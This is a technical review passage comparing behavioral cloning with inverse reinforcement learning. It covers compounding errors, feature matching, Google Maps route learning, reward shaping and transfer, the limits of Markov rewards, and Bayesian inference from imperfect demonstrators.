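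Errors can grow even faster when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle or the force of a grip. A clone never reproduces such a number exactly, so its performance depends on how much each deviation grows. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even if the clone meets a standard bound on its error in the states the demonstrator visits. At that rate, a deviation of one millimeter exceeds a meter after ten steps.

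According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), researchers have known about compounding errors since Pomerleau's first work, and the problem is milder when states and actions are discrete. Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that in such settings, changing the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, may be enough to remove the harmful dependence on task length. But Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that in continuous control no change to the learning procedure can keep errors from growing exponentially, so the remedy has to come from the data or from how the machine carries out its actions.

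One way to improve the data is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon introduced in 2011. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the clone acts, an expert gives the right action for each state the clone reached, and the clone retrains on the enlarged dataset. This shows the clone how to recover from its own mistakes, but it requires an available expert. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, points out that there is rarely one to ask when the data are records of past trips.

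Another remedy is action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* shows that a policy that decides at every step, but bases each decision on an earlier state, reduces compounding errors exactly as much as chunking does. This casts doubt on the common explanation that chunking works because a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer opportunities to go wrong.

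### Planning from an inferred reward

Ng and Russell proposed instead to infer the demonstrator's reward function from the recordings and then find a policy that achieves high reward. If a gust of wind pushes the car toward the shoulder, a cloned policy has no example to copy. A planner can still compare actions, because its transition model predicts that steering left will bring the car back into the lane, where the reward is higher.

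This works only if the reward is defined on the shoulder. A table of rewards for recorded states would have no entry for it, and neither would a table of recorded actions. A reward built from features such as lane position and distance to the nearest car applies there if the features capture what the driver cares about. The transition model must also be accurate in places the demonstrator never went. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that behavioral cloning needs neither a reward nor a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the machine can interact with the environment once it has the reward. It therefore requires a model or practice instead of more demonstrations.

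It is uncertain how much of this plan was already in the 1998 paper. Arora and Doshi describe apprenticeship learning as a use that later expanded the range of applications. Some secondhand summaries list it among Russell's original reasons, but they may be merging the 1998 paper with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000. The safest date for the motive is therefore 2000. The 2000 paper did not test the idea on a human expert.

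### Matching totals instead of actions

Pieter Abbeel and Ng carried out the first full test in 2004. They wanted to infer the reward because, although both could drive competently, neither believed he could write down a reward function for driving well.

Abbeel and Ng kept the weighted sum of features from the 2000 paper, which they wrote as R(s) = w·φ(s), with w for the list of weights. The value of a policy then depends on the policy only through its expected feature totals:

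μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

value of π = w·μ(π)

The weights are unknown, but the observer can estimate the demonstrator's totals, μ_E, by adding up the features in the recordings. If the machine's totals are close to these, its value must be close too, whatever the weights are:

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, calculated as in Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the demonstrator's totals are 6.0 for time in the right lane and 0 for time in collision, and the machine's are 5.9 and 0.1. The distance between them is about 0.14. As long as the weights have a length of at most 1, the machine's total reward is at most about 0.14 less than the demonstrator's, whether the demonstrator hates collisions or enjoys them.

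To find a policy with matching totals, the algorithm uses the same kind of rounds as the third algorithm in the 2000 paper. In each round, it chooses the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It stops when that margin is at most ε. Then, whatever the demonstrator's weights are, at least one of the policies found is worth at most ε less than the demonstrator's.

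Which policy that is depends on the weights, which are still unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest letting a person look at the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the machine can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make its average totals match the expert's.

Such a mixture can meet the guarantee and still behave nothing like the demonstrator. Suppose speed is the only feature, the demonstrator always drives at 60 miles an hour, and the car can drive at anything from 40 to 80. If reward is proportional to speed, the best policy is one of the two extremes. The machine could match the demonstrator by tossing a coin before each trip and driving at 40 or 80 all the way. Whatever the weight on speed, this earns the same average reward as a steady 60. An extra feature for staying near 60 would rule it out, so the value of the guarantee depends on which features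 are included. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features miss part of the true reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the size of the missing part.

They also prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and calculate how many demonstrations are enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a larger road network or a more complicated driving policy does not by itself require more demonstrations. But the formula is very conservative. With 64 features and a 5 percent chance of failure, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible value.

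### A large grid and a simulated highway

The first experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which 30 percent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward, and gave the algorithm one feature for each region. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy. The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations.

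The comparison methods needed many more demonstrations. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had seen one and otherwise moved at random. Others learned a single rule for each region, either the most common action there or the observed mix of actions. At the start, these did better than the first method, but they never reached the demonstrator's level because the right move can differ within a region.

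The result shows how much a good reward model can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the comparison favored Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. It had the exact transition model and features that could represent the true reward perfectly. The clones had neither, and they were simple even for cloning methods. When Abbeel and Ng also told their algorithm which regions carried a reward, it needed even fewer demonstrations, which confirms how much the choice of features matters.

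In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The car traveled at a fixed 56 miles an hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The reward had 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers looked at the policies and selected one for that style.

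| Style of driving | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, machine | Weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

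The machine reproduced each style recognizably, and the weights on collisions had the expected signs, with a weight close to zero for the style that ignored other cars. Some details matched less closely. When trying to hit other cars, the driver spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane, while the machine spent only 32 percent. The evidence is also limited because there was one driver, the researchers chose the policies themselves, and they did not compare the results with a clone.

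Researchers later applied this approach to harder problems. Arora and Doshi credit helicopter flight with bringing inverse reinforcement learning to wide attention. In that project, researchers used flight recordings to infer an expert pilot's weights on 24 features. They then used the resulting reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced maneuvers. Abbeel, Ng and Zico Kolter taught a four-legged robot to cross rough ground using a reward of 25 features, inferred from a chosen path and about 20 labeled footsteps.

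### A good driver with the wrong reward

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance, not the reward itself. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the inferred weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for being off the road on either side. Taken literally, these weights mean the driver would much rather leave the road than use the right lane. The recording contains no evidence of that preference because the driver never left the middle lane, but the machine didn't need such evidence to stay in the middle lane too.

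Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests viewing these intermediate rewards as classifiers. In each round, the supposed reward function separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy whose behavior the function would classify as the demonstrator's. The rounds end when no such classifier can separate the demonstrator from the policies found by more than ε. On this view, the method is still imitation, but it copies the results of the demonstrator's behavior instead of the individual actions.

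The usual measure of success, which Arora and Doshi recommend, is how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. This loss can be zero even if the machine acts differently from the expert, as long as both are optimal. They explain that comparing the inferred and true rewards number by number is not useful, because rescaling a reward does not change behavior. Counting the states in which two policies differ can also mislead, because a mistake in a single state may ruin the whole task.

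A successful helicopter flight does not show that the pilot was maximizing the inferred reward, just as the driving results do not show that the simulated driver disliked the right lane. The success of these systems supports inverse reinforcement learning as a way to build machines, but adds little evidence that it can reveal what people or animals want.

### When copying is enough

Inverse reinforcement learning does not generally need less data than cloning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its guarantees for one form of inverse reinforcement learning with the guarantees Foster and colleagues proved for cloning. As demonstrations accumulate, the mismatch between learned and demonstrated behavior shrinks at the same rate for both methods if they use the same number of features. Both guarantees require a model that can represent the expert well. The choice between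 the methods then depends largely on whether the reward or the policy is easier to describe with the available features. The paper also identifies settings in which inverse reinforcement learning performs better.

Cloning is often the better choice when the machine will stay close to the situations in the recordings. It is simple, needs little computation, and doesn't assume that the demonstrator's actions are optimal, as Rawat and Rust point out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. People can demonstrate this much more easily than they can specify it. To plan a grasp from an inferred reward, a robot would also need an accurate model of how wet cups slip.

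The survey also reports that learning from recorded human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. It recommends that engineers check for causes such as poor data coverage and differences between training and use before blaming imitation itself for a failure. This is a reasonable correction to the older view that compounding errors doom cloning. But the survey also states that a clone can match the recorded actions closely and still fail when it acts on its own.

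Inferring a reward is more useful than copying actions when part of the problem changes but the demonstrator's preferences stay the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* recommends cloning for predicting a traveler's next turn or means of transport under familiar conditions, and reward learning when destinations, networks or constraints change. It advises against using cloning to judge whether travelers would be better off, because a cloned policy contains no measure of what they value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also considers inverse reinforcement learning the more generalizable approach.

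### Routes for Google Maps

Route planning meets these conditions unusually well, because every trip has its own destination while preferences about roads stay much the same. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) describes the Google Maps system that learned from 110 million trips. Its road network has 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and a trip ends when it reaches the destination. The reward for each stretch is zero or less and depends on features such as travel time, distance, surface and type of road.

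A table of rewards holds one number for each turn a driver can make from each stretch of road, regardless of destination. A table of policies would need separate choices for every destination, making it up to 200 million times as large. A neural network could compress the policy table, but the app would have to run the network at every step of every requested route. Google can instead calculate the rewards once, store them and use a standard search program to find the best route to any destination.

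The system applies softmax choice to the next ten steps of a route and assumes that the traveler takes the single best path after that. This setting gave the most accurate routes of any Barnes and colleagues tried, and it trained 70 percent faster than a maximum-entropy method, which applies softmax choice to the whole route. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing the nearby options and approximating the rest.

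Barnes and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of trips for which the best route under the inferred reward exactly matched the route the traveler took. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percent for driving and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers, relative to an earlier system with hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, and the average overlap between the recommended and actual routes rose from 69.1 to 72.1 percent. The two-wheeler figure comes from a smaller test because worldwide data were not available.

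These are substantial improvements for a service of that size, and they show that an inferred reward can beat a hand-tuned one. Barnes and colleagues did not compare the system with a clone, however, so the improvements are not evidence that it beats direct imitation. The recordings also come from people who were using the app's navigation at the time, so some of the routes may reflect the app's recommendations as well as the travelers' preferences.

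Most of the gain came from a more detailed reward. In a test covering nine metropolitan areas, a reward with about 3,900 parameters worldwide matched 45.5 percent of car trips. Adding a neural network and a separate parameter for every stretch of road brought the total to about 360 million parameters and raised the match to 50.3 percent. The older maximum-entropy method reached 50.1 percent with the same detailed reward, so the new algorithm mainly improved speed.

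Some of those parameters correct errors in the map and have little to do with what travelers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which canceled the penalty for private property. This improves routes in Nottingham, but the parameter doesn't apply to any other road.

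## Whether a reward function is the shortest and most transferable description of a task

Ng and Russell preferred inferring a reward to copying actions because they believed the reward, "rather than the policy", gives the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, according to a passage of their 2000 paper quoted in The Gradient. Lecture slides from McGill University call this a presupposition. The term is fair because the paper's experiments tested whether a method could recover a reward but never used the recovered reward in a changed environment. Succinctness, robustness and transferability are separate claims, and later work has supported some better than others.

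### A short reward and a long policy

In a grid of 100 by 100 cells with a single goal, the reward function only has to specify the goal cell, which takes about 13 bits. A policy written as a table has to give one of four directions for each of the 10,000 cells, which takes 20,000 bits.

This comparison overstates the reward's advantage, because a policy doesn't have to be a table. If the grid has no walls, "go sideways to the goal's column, then up or down to the goal" is a complete policy, and it is about as short as the reward. Walls make the policy longer, but the reward is then useless without a map. A map with one bit per cell, for wall or floor, takes 10,000 bits, so the reward and map together are about half as long as the policy table. Using them also requires the ability to plan a route, whereas using the table only requires looking up an entry.

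The saving is much larger when many tasks share one map. The map and a list of all 10,000 possible goals take about 143,000 bits, while a separate policy table for every goal takes 200 million bits. Google Maps makes the same kind of saving by using one set of inferred rewards for every destination.

For some tasks the policy is simpler than the reward. A thermostat's policy is "heat when the room is below 20 degrees". A reward that makes this rule optimal has to weigh the cost of fuel against each degree of cold, and planning from it requires a model of how fast the house cools. "Stop at every red light" is also a short rule, though the reasons for it involve crashes, fines, delays and what other drivers expect. Slides on the work of Abbeel and Ng contain the opposite assumption about driving as a whole, that the policy is typically very complex and the reward often fairly succinct. That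 assumption is plausible for driving but does not hold for all tasks.

An observer can't find an agent's real reward just by looking for the shortest one that fits its behavior, because the shortest is always the all-zero reward, which defines no task.

### When a wall moves

Suppose an agent in a grid receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere, γ is 0.9, and the agent knows a 12-step route to the goal. If a wall then blocks that route, a copied policy still sends the agent along it and into the wall. The reward function transfers unchanged, because a planner can use it with a new map to find the shortest remaining route, which takes 16 steps. Reaching the goal is now worth 0.9¹⁶ × 10, or 1.85, instead of 2.82, but never reaching it is worth 0, so the agent takes the detour.

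It does so because it pays for being at the goal. The two places A and B from the earlier example show what happens otherwise. Let the true reward be 1 at B and 0 at A, with γ still at 0.9. The agent moves from A to B and stays there. Now suppose the observer infers a reward that pays for actions:

| | True reward | Inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move, at A | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay, at A | 0 | 0 |
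| Stay, at B | 1 | 0.9 |
| Move, at B | 1 | 0 |

The inferred reward makes the same policy optimal as the true reward does, and even an agent that follows softmax choice would pick each action with the same probability under both rewards. Further observation in this environment therefore could not show that the inferred reward is wrong.

Then the floor at each place becomes a moving belt. An agent that stands still is carried to the other place, while an agent that tries to move walks against the belt and stays where it is. Under the true reward, the agent should now stand still at A, ride to B and walk in place there, which is worth 9. An agent that plans from the inferred reward collects 0.9 for every step it walks at A. It therefore walks at A forever, as a cloned policy would, and never reaches B, so it earns nothing under the true reward.

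### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The theorem behind this failure appeared in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a paper about a different problem, reward shaping. Designers often shape rewards by giving a learning agent extra ones to guide it toward the goal. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step toward the goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can earn more by going back and forth than by arriving. The paper traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards of the wrong form.

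In the right form, the designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that steps toward the goal and back again now gains nothing, because the extra terms cancel over a whole history. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted once, subtracts it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something about the environment.

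The inferred reward in the table is the true reward with shaping added. The potentials are the values of the two places, 9 for A and 10 for B. Moving from A earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and staying at A earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. Similarly, staying at B earns 0 and moving from B earns −0.9. Adding 0.9 to all four numbers gives the right-hand column.

The shaping was harmless before the belts because "move" at A led to B, as the calculation assumed. A reward that depends only on the state and the action still rewards moving at A as if the agent would arrive at B. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument to explain why inferred rewards can fail in new environments. Recalculating the extra terms with the actual destinations makes them cancel again. Walking at A then earns −0.9 and standing still earns 0, which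 is correct on the moving belt.

An inferred reward can fail at a new discount factor even when the destinations stay the same. Suppose the potentials are 10 for A and 0 for B, and the observer inferred the reward from an agent with γ = 0.9. At that γ, going from A to B and staying there is worth −1 under the shaped reward, and staying at A is worth −10, so the agent goes to B, as it should. At γ = 0.5, going to B is worth −9 and staying at A is worth −2, so the agent stays at A, though B is better under the true reward at any discount factor above zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if a model of behavior gives the same predictions with and without shaping, a reward inferred with it may fail at another discount factor.

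### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues proposed a remedy, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains two neural networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the machine's, while the machine learns to take steps that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

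D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the machine's current policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. When the two sets of steps have become indistinguishable, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. That is the amount by which an action's Q value falls short of the (smoothed) value of the state. For A and B, apart from the smoothing, these are the numbers 0 and −0.9 from the calculation above. Left unrestricted, the method therefore learns exactly the kind of reward that fails on the belts.

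The remedy is to split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can account for the shaping, and g is restricted to depend only on the state. If the environment has no randomness and the true reward also depends only on the state, g converges to the true reward plus a constant, and h converges to the value plus a constant. The machine then uses only g in the new environment.

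The guarantee requires all states to be linked. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Suppose an agent has to change floors at every step. It spends half its time upstairs whatever it does, so its behavior can't reveal whether it prefers upstairs or downstairs. In a building where it may stay on one floor, that preference could determine what it does. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the requirement in terms of the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its independent rows.

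Fu and colleagues first tried the method on random environments with 16 states and four actions. The version that learned a reward based only on states recovered the true reward and led to optimal behavior under new transition probabilities. When the reward depended on both states and actions, the method did only slightly better than chance.

They then tested two simulated bodies. The first, a point, had to get through a small maze. The way to the goal led around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side in the test. The second, a four-legged "ant", learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows average scores over five runs, where higher is better. GAIL, an earlier method, trains a policy against a discriminator but yields no usable reward. GAN-GCL, also an earlier method, compares whole trajectories.

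| | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL, copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the inferred reward was almost as good as the true one. With the inferred reward, the ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. But it scored only 41 percent as much as the same body did with the true reward. The copied policy did not move the ant forward at all.

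A state-only reward can't account for effort or anything else that depends on the action. In a test without transfer, AIRL scored 1,840 on a simulated running task with an unrestricted reward and only 892 with a state-only one. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider this restriction too strict. Their reward may depend on the action, but only through a learned summary of state and action that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible.

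Fu and colleagues also state, too broadly, that a reward must be state-only to work under all dynamics. This is true of rewards for states and actions when the true reward depends only on the state. But if a reward can also depend on the next state, the 1999 theorem allows any amount of shaping in every environment.

### How different the training environments must be

Without a restriction on the reward, an observer who sees only one environment can't be sure that the reward they infer will transfer to another. The 2024 paper on partial identifiability proves this for a wide class of behavior models in which only the average reward of an action matters. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 2 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 4 for X and 0 for Y, so both reward functions predict the same behavior. In an environment where the probability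 of X is 90 percent, the averages become 2 and 3.6, and the best action may differ between the two reward functions.

Cao and colleagues had shown that two sufficiently different environments are enough, and later work made "sufficiently different" precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review a test that Paul Rolland and colleagues proposed in 2022. With N states, each environment hides N independent ways of changing the reward without changing behavior, one for each state's potential. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the only change they both hide is adding the same number everywhere. This is the case when

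rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2N − 1

Here P⁰ and P¹ contain the two transition models, and the matrix E maps each state-action pair to its state.

The rank test assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the test is satisfied, but a slightly imperfect observer infers the opposite of the true reward. There are two places, and only the second carries a reward. The agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next in the first environment and a very small effect in the second environment. Any effect larger than zero satisfies the test. But an observer who infers a penalty for the second place will find both policies almost optimal, because the agent's actions hardly change where it goes. In a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to leave the second place, an agent following the reversed reward would leave.

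They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments hide the reward. If the observed behavior is within ε₀ of optimal under the inferred reward in both training environments, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε₀ / (c × sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this guarantee about 91 times weaker. The constant c can also be extremely small. For softmax choice, the bound includes a factor that reaches about 485 million when γ is 0.9 and the largest reward equals 1/β, so the formula is better as a guide to what matters than as a certificate. In tests on a windy grid, with one demonstrator facing a north wind and one an east wind, rewards did transfer better when the wind was stronger and the two environments therefore differed more.

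An engineer can sometimes choose the training environments, for example by changing the friction of an object a robot handles. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that picks the environment in which the next demonstration should reveal most about the reward. They proved that, after a warm-up phase, the loss in the available environments shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. For other environments, the bound on the loss has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce it.

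They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave the machine 100 demonstrations from up to ten environments and then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss in the new environments, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten environments all differed from one another by a similar amount, and in the second, some were much more alike than others.

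| | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward inferred in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy cloned in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy trained to imitate in varied environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward inferred from all ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, the opposite of what one would expect from the claim of 2000. The rewards in this experiment could depend on the action, so the mistake with "move" was possible. In the first column, variety in the environments helped far more than the choice between reward and policy, and even an imitated policy came close to the inferred rewards. In the second column, the reward had a clear advantage only when the machine could choose its environments.

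In a set of 100 random mazes, the method often made the surprising choice of a demonstration in a maze where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that no cell it could reach was better than another. Without the warm-up phase, 20 selected demonstrations achieved as much in the mazes as 100 taken in rotation.

### What "robust" can mean

A task description could be robust to several kinds of error. One is a disturbance during the task, such as a gust of wind. A planner with a good model can correct for the gust, but a cloned policy may not.

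Another is an error in the description itself. If an inferred reward is off by at most e in every state, no policy's value is off by more than e/(1 − γ). A planner that compares policies using the inferred reward therefore loses at most twice that amount, in any environment. With γ at 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, even if the planner takes entirely different actions. This advantage requires the inferred rewards to be close to the true ones, which a good fit to behavior doesn't ensure. The reward for "move" fitted the behavior perfectly but was off by as much as 1.

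Small changes in the environment are a third case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward inferred in one environment still works approximately in others that are similar enough. A cloned policy can also work approximately in a nearly identical environment, so their theorem doesn't show that the reward is more robust than the policy.

The observer can also be wrong about how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Skalse (2025), in a thesis also titled *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives conditions for when such an error leads to false conclusions about the reward. The problem may be manageable if small errors in the model of behavior cause only small errors in the reward, but Skalse warns that it may be practically insurmountable if they cause large ones, since no simple model captures how people act. A cloned policy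 is more robust to this kind of error because cloning makes no assumption about why the demonstrator acts as it does.

### Tasks that no reward describes

The 2000 claim also depends on every task having a reward function. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assumption the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals amount to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested it for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward.

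A caretaker who alternates between two rooms illustrates why. In each room he sets the lamp to on or off, and the state records only which room he is in. His task is to keep exactly one of the two lamps on. If he starts in room 1, the value of a policy is

V = (r₁ + γr₂) / (1 − γ²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for what he does in each room. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies, on/off and off/on, uses each of the four possible rewards once. So does adding the values of the two unacceptable ones, on/on and off/off. The sums are therefore equal, and no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

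Whether a suitable reward exists also depends on how strict the requirement is. Suppose the caretaker only has to keep at least one lamp on, which makes three of the four policies acceptable. Any reward that makes those three equally good makes the fourth equally good too. If they only have to be better than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each lamp that is on works, though it ranks two lamps above one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give a two-state example with the same structure. For a given task in a finite environment, their algorithms find a suitable reward efficiently or establish that none exists.

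One reply is to add information to the state. If the caretaker's state includes the lamp in the other room, a reward of 1 whenever exactly one lamp is on describes his task, though less succinctly. Rewards that depend on the entire history are even more general, but Abel, Dabney and colleagues doubt that a machine could learn them, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

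Michael Bowling and colleagues replied in 2023 with an exact condition. As Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences treat delay. One axiom requires a definite ranking, or a tie, between any two outcomes, which excludes people who find a walk on the beach and a breakfast impossible to compare. Another excludes some common attitudes to risk, such as paying extra for certainty. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep using rewards, but they ask researchers to recognize what a reward cannot represent.

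*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of task that are likely to matter in practice: risk-sensitive tasks, tasks with several objectives, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Always keeping a way back open is a modal task. Feeding two dogs so that whichever dog gets less still gets as much as possible is a task with two objectives. If there are ten portions and the reward is a fixed amount for each portion a dog gets, an even split scores the average of giving everything to one dog and giving everything to the other. The even split is the right answer, but it can never score higher than both of those extremes.

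An observer can still fit a reward to an agent whose aim is not a reward. If the caretaker always leaves the lamp off in room 1 and on in room 2, a reward for these two actions fits his behavior perfectly. But if the lamp in room 1 gets stuck on, he will start switching off the one in room 2, while a machine that plans from the inferred reward will leave both on.

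## Inferring a reward from an agent that does not act optimally

Russell defined the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent "is optimizing", according to Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). An observer who assumes that the agent acts optimally can rule out every reward function under which a different action would have been better. But a person may pursue a reward badly, and if an action was a mistake, the observer rules out the true reward function.

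### One slip in a hundred steps

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the true reward is 1 at place B and 0 at place A. The agent stays at B for 99 steps, then carelessly goes back to A. An observer who assumes optimal behavior must conclude that staying at B and leaving it are equally good, which is possible only if R(A) = R(B). This one mistake rules out the true reward and every other reward that makes one place better than the other. The 99 correct steps cannot outweigh it, because a reward must satisfy all the inequalities to remain a candidate.

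Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if an observer assumes an agent behaves optimally and the agent follows any other rule, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

An observer can instead look for the reward that makes the agent's mistakes as small as possible, as Nathan Ratliff and two colleagues did in 2006. But in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected that this works poorly when no single reward makes the behavior both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They found that there is often no such reward, either because people make mistakes or because the observer's description of the situation leaves something out.

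### Mistakes as noise

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the strict rule with softmax choice, so that a worse action is unlikely but possible. They then applied Bayes's theorem:

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × …

P(R) is the probability the observer assigns to a reward function before seeing any actions, and each other factor is the softmax probability of one observed action.

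Suppose an observer of the cyclist with the soft tire considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first, that pumping is worth 1 more to her than riding or that it is worth 1 less. If β is 1, each morning she pumps multiplies the odds in favor of the first possibility by e, or about 2.72, and each morning she rides divides them by e. After nine mornings of pumping and one of riding, the odds are e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. If the observer had assumed that she always acts optimally, the same ten mornings would have ruled out both possibilities.

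The method assigns a probability to every reward function instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine acting on these probabilities does best, on average, by planning with the mean of the possible rewards. They also showed that Ng and Russell's 2000 rule is equivalent to picking the most probable reward if the expert is optimal, the observer knows the whole policy, and P(R) gives higher probability to rewards close to zero in a particular way.

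The Bayesian method was tested on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect demonstrators. One was a Q-learner stopped before it had found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's method, and its policies lost less value. The second demonstrator's mistakes were not random, but they were probably mild, since it looked almost as far ahead as it needed to.

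Softmax choice adds another unknown, β, and the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in value. The cyclist pumps on 73 percent of mornings if the difference is 1 and β is 1, and also if the difference is 2 and β is 0.5. The same choices therefore also fit a cyclist who cares twice as much but is half as sensitive to differences in value.

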